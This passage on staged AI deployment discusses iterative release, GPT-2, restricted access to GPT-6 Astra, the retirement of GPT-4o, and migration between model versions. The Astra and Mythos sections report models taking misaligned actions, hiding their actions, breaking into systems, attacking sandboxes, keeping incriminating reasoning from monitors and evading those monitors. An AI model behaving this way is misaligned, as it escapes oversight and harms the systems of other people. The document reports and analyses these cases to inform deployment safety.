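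A low forecast of harm should never be the only reason to release a model. A high forecast is more useful because it can justify a delay before anyone is harmed.

### The argument for iterative deployment

A developer can learn whatever tests miss only once a system is in use. OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and learning from each. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He argued that gradual releases give the public and governments time to adapt, whereas one sudden release of a far more powerful system would give them none.

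The argument for staged release is strongest when early harms are small and visible, and when the developer can undo them. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day, but it can't take back a stolen password or a weapon design that the model has already given to someone. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model either, because anyone can keep a copy.

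A random canary gives little protection against this kind of harm. Suppose one user in 100,000 would misuse the model successfully, and a single success is a disaster. If a service with 10 million users starts with 1% of them, it gives 100,000 people access, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 63%.

Supporters of iterative deployment reply that the developer can choose first users it trusts, instead of choosing them at random, and can block the most dangerous abilities for everybody else. They also argue that withholding a model deprives defenders of a tool that attackers may soon obtain elsewhere. Altman also accepted in his essay that the balance of benefits and risks could shift, and said that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

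These replies are reasonable, but they give up part of the original argument. A small group of trusted users teaches the developer little about the people it has excluded. Some risks also begin before any customer has access, because employees and automated agents use the model first. What the developer learns from the next stage is worth the risk only if it could repair or contain the worst plausible result.

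#### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's first well-known staged release was GPT-2, a model that wrote short passages of text. In February 2019, the company published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, because it feared people would use the largest to produce misleading news and spam. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

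OpenAI released each stage to everyone and couldn't withdraw it, so the stages limited how capable the available model was rather than who could use it. The nine months gave researchers time to study how well people and software could detect the model's text. But OpenAI didn't fully control the schedule, because two graduates published their own copy of the largest model in August 2019, more than two months before the official release. A developer that relies on delay therefore has to consider how soon others could produce a similar model.

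### Restricted access in 2026

By 2026, the leading developers were restricting some models, or some of their abilities, to selected users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April of that year but did not make it available to the general public. According to Anthropic's risk report, employees used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic tasks, and certain customers had access through a limited research preview.

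The report says that Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own, but had seen that it was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had also tried to hide what they were doing. Such behaviour matters more inside the company than the word "preview" suggests, because an employee's coding agent may be able to change important systems. Internal use is therefore a deployment stage with its own risks, and it needs its own limits and a way to stop it.

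Anthropic's access programme is called Glasswing. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI and Google also reserve their most capable cybersecurity configurations for vetted users, so the versions businesses can buy without vetting are deliberately somewhat less capable.

#### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has judged to have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its risk framework. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had already delayed parts of the model's development. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused certain training for two weeks and held back one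 large training run until 28 August.

Access then opened in this order:

1. **Inside OpenAI.** The model had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
2. **Selected organisations, from 3 September.** Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which serves cybersecurity customers, came first, as Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reported.
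3. **Paying ChatGPT users and developers.** OpenAI promised them access "in the coming days".

OpenAI released some abilities on a separate schedule. Fast Company Middle East reported that the public version refuses advanced tasks such as discovering exploits, while a small group of trusted defenders got a less restricted version. OpenAI planned to expand that group later. The same weights can therefore be in general release for writing reports and still at an early stage of release for security research.

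OpenAI also added a monitor to every use of Astra that involves tools. It checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but in a developer's own software the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI released the model and the monitor together, so a customer whose task failed in the first week had to find out which one had caused the failure.

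The evidence for the safeguards comes mostly from OpenAI. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems, Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra could therefore have been flagged less often partly because its misbehaviour is harder to detect, although OpenAI's other tests also point to better alignment.

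The staged rollout annoyed many customers. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes subscribers who were paying for the best model but could not use it and had no firm date for access. OpenAI reset their usage limits as compensation. Most of the complaints were about communication, which a developer can improve without shortening the stages. Even if it can't promise a date, it can tell customers which result it needs before giving the next group access.

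#### The version OpenAI held back

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*, so the problem with Astra did not hold up Sol. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

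GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November 2026. This time, subscribers on several paid plans and outside developers got access on the first day, Webtekno reported. By then, OpenAI had run Astra's safeguards in public for more than two months, which may explain the shorter sequence. But the new model was also the first OpenAI had released with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and the company extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. Experience with one version is useful evidence about the safeguards but weaker evidence about a model with new abilities, just as five successful phases at Rogers were little evidence about the sixth.

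Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra before its release spared OpenAI a rollback. No customer had built anything on it, and nobody had to give it up.

### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Some subscribers had built working routines around GPT-4o and others were attached to its manner, and they protested immediately. Within about a day, Altman said that paying users would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and OpenAI soon put it back on the menu for them. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

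The GPT-5 launch made at least three changes at once. ChatGPT got a new model, a system that chose automatically between quick and slow versions of it, and a shorter menu of models. The automatic system broke down for part of the first day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users who disliked an answer could not tell whether the new model was worse or the system had picked the wrong version, and they had no old model to compare it with.

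OpenAI could have launched GPT-5 and left the old models in place for a few months. That would have cost money, because each model needs its own servers, and the longer menu would have confused some people. But OpenAI would also have learned who still chose the old models, and why, before anyone lost them. Average ratings wouldn't have revealed this, since a minority can depend heavily on something that most users never notice.

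OpenAI gave users more warning before the final removal. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and many protested again. Two weeks is a short time to replace a working routine, but users could save their material and try the alternatives. The notice did not apply to companies that accessed the model through their own software.

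### Dated versions and retirement

Companies that build products on another company's model usually have more control over updates than ChatGPT's users, because they can request a dated version. For example, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one particular version, while "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently recommends. A company that uses the dated name can test the next version and switch when it is ready, but one that uses the general name gets the new version when OpenAI rolls it out.

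A dated model name fixes the weights, but not necessarily the rest of the system. In 2025, routing errors affected customers who had not changed the version of Claude they requested.

The provider eventually retires each version, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice. It has also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but that doesn't help a customer whose software has stopped working. For a customer who hasn't switched to another model by then, retirement is a single-event deployment on a date the provider chose, and the customer can't go back to the old model.

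Prompts are usually the hard part of moving to a new model. Yu and colleagues' tests showed that the same upgrade can make one prompt work much worse and another work better. Engineers should therefore release each prompt together with its model. They should also roll the two back together, because a prompt written for the new model may do badly on the old one.

Say the online service gets 60 days' notice. Its engineers could use the time like this:

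| Days after the notice | Work |
|---|---|
| **1–14** | Run the fixed test questions on both models and revise the prompts |
| **15–21** | Run the new model in shadow mode and read the answers that differ |
| **22–28** | Give it to 1% of customers, then 10% |
| **29–38** | Give it to 50%, keeping the other half on the old model for comparison |
| **39–45** | Move everyone else |
| **46–60** | Watch for slow faults while the old model is still available |

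The last two weeks matter most. If the engineers begin on day 30 and follow the same steps, the old model becomes unavailable while half their customers are still using it, and those customers all switch at once, even if the new prompts aren't ready. A company with many prompts can start with those where a mistake would do little harm, such as suggesting a help page, and leave refunds until it has more experience with the new model.

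The engineers can also reduce the deadline's risk by testing a second model from another provider in advance. Its answers will differ too, but the engineers can switch to it if the recommended replacement fails after day 60. They should save each model's answers to the fixed test questions before the provider withdraws it, because they won't be able to query it afterward.
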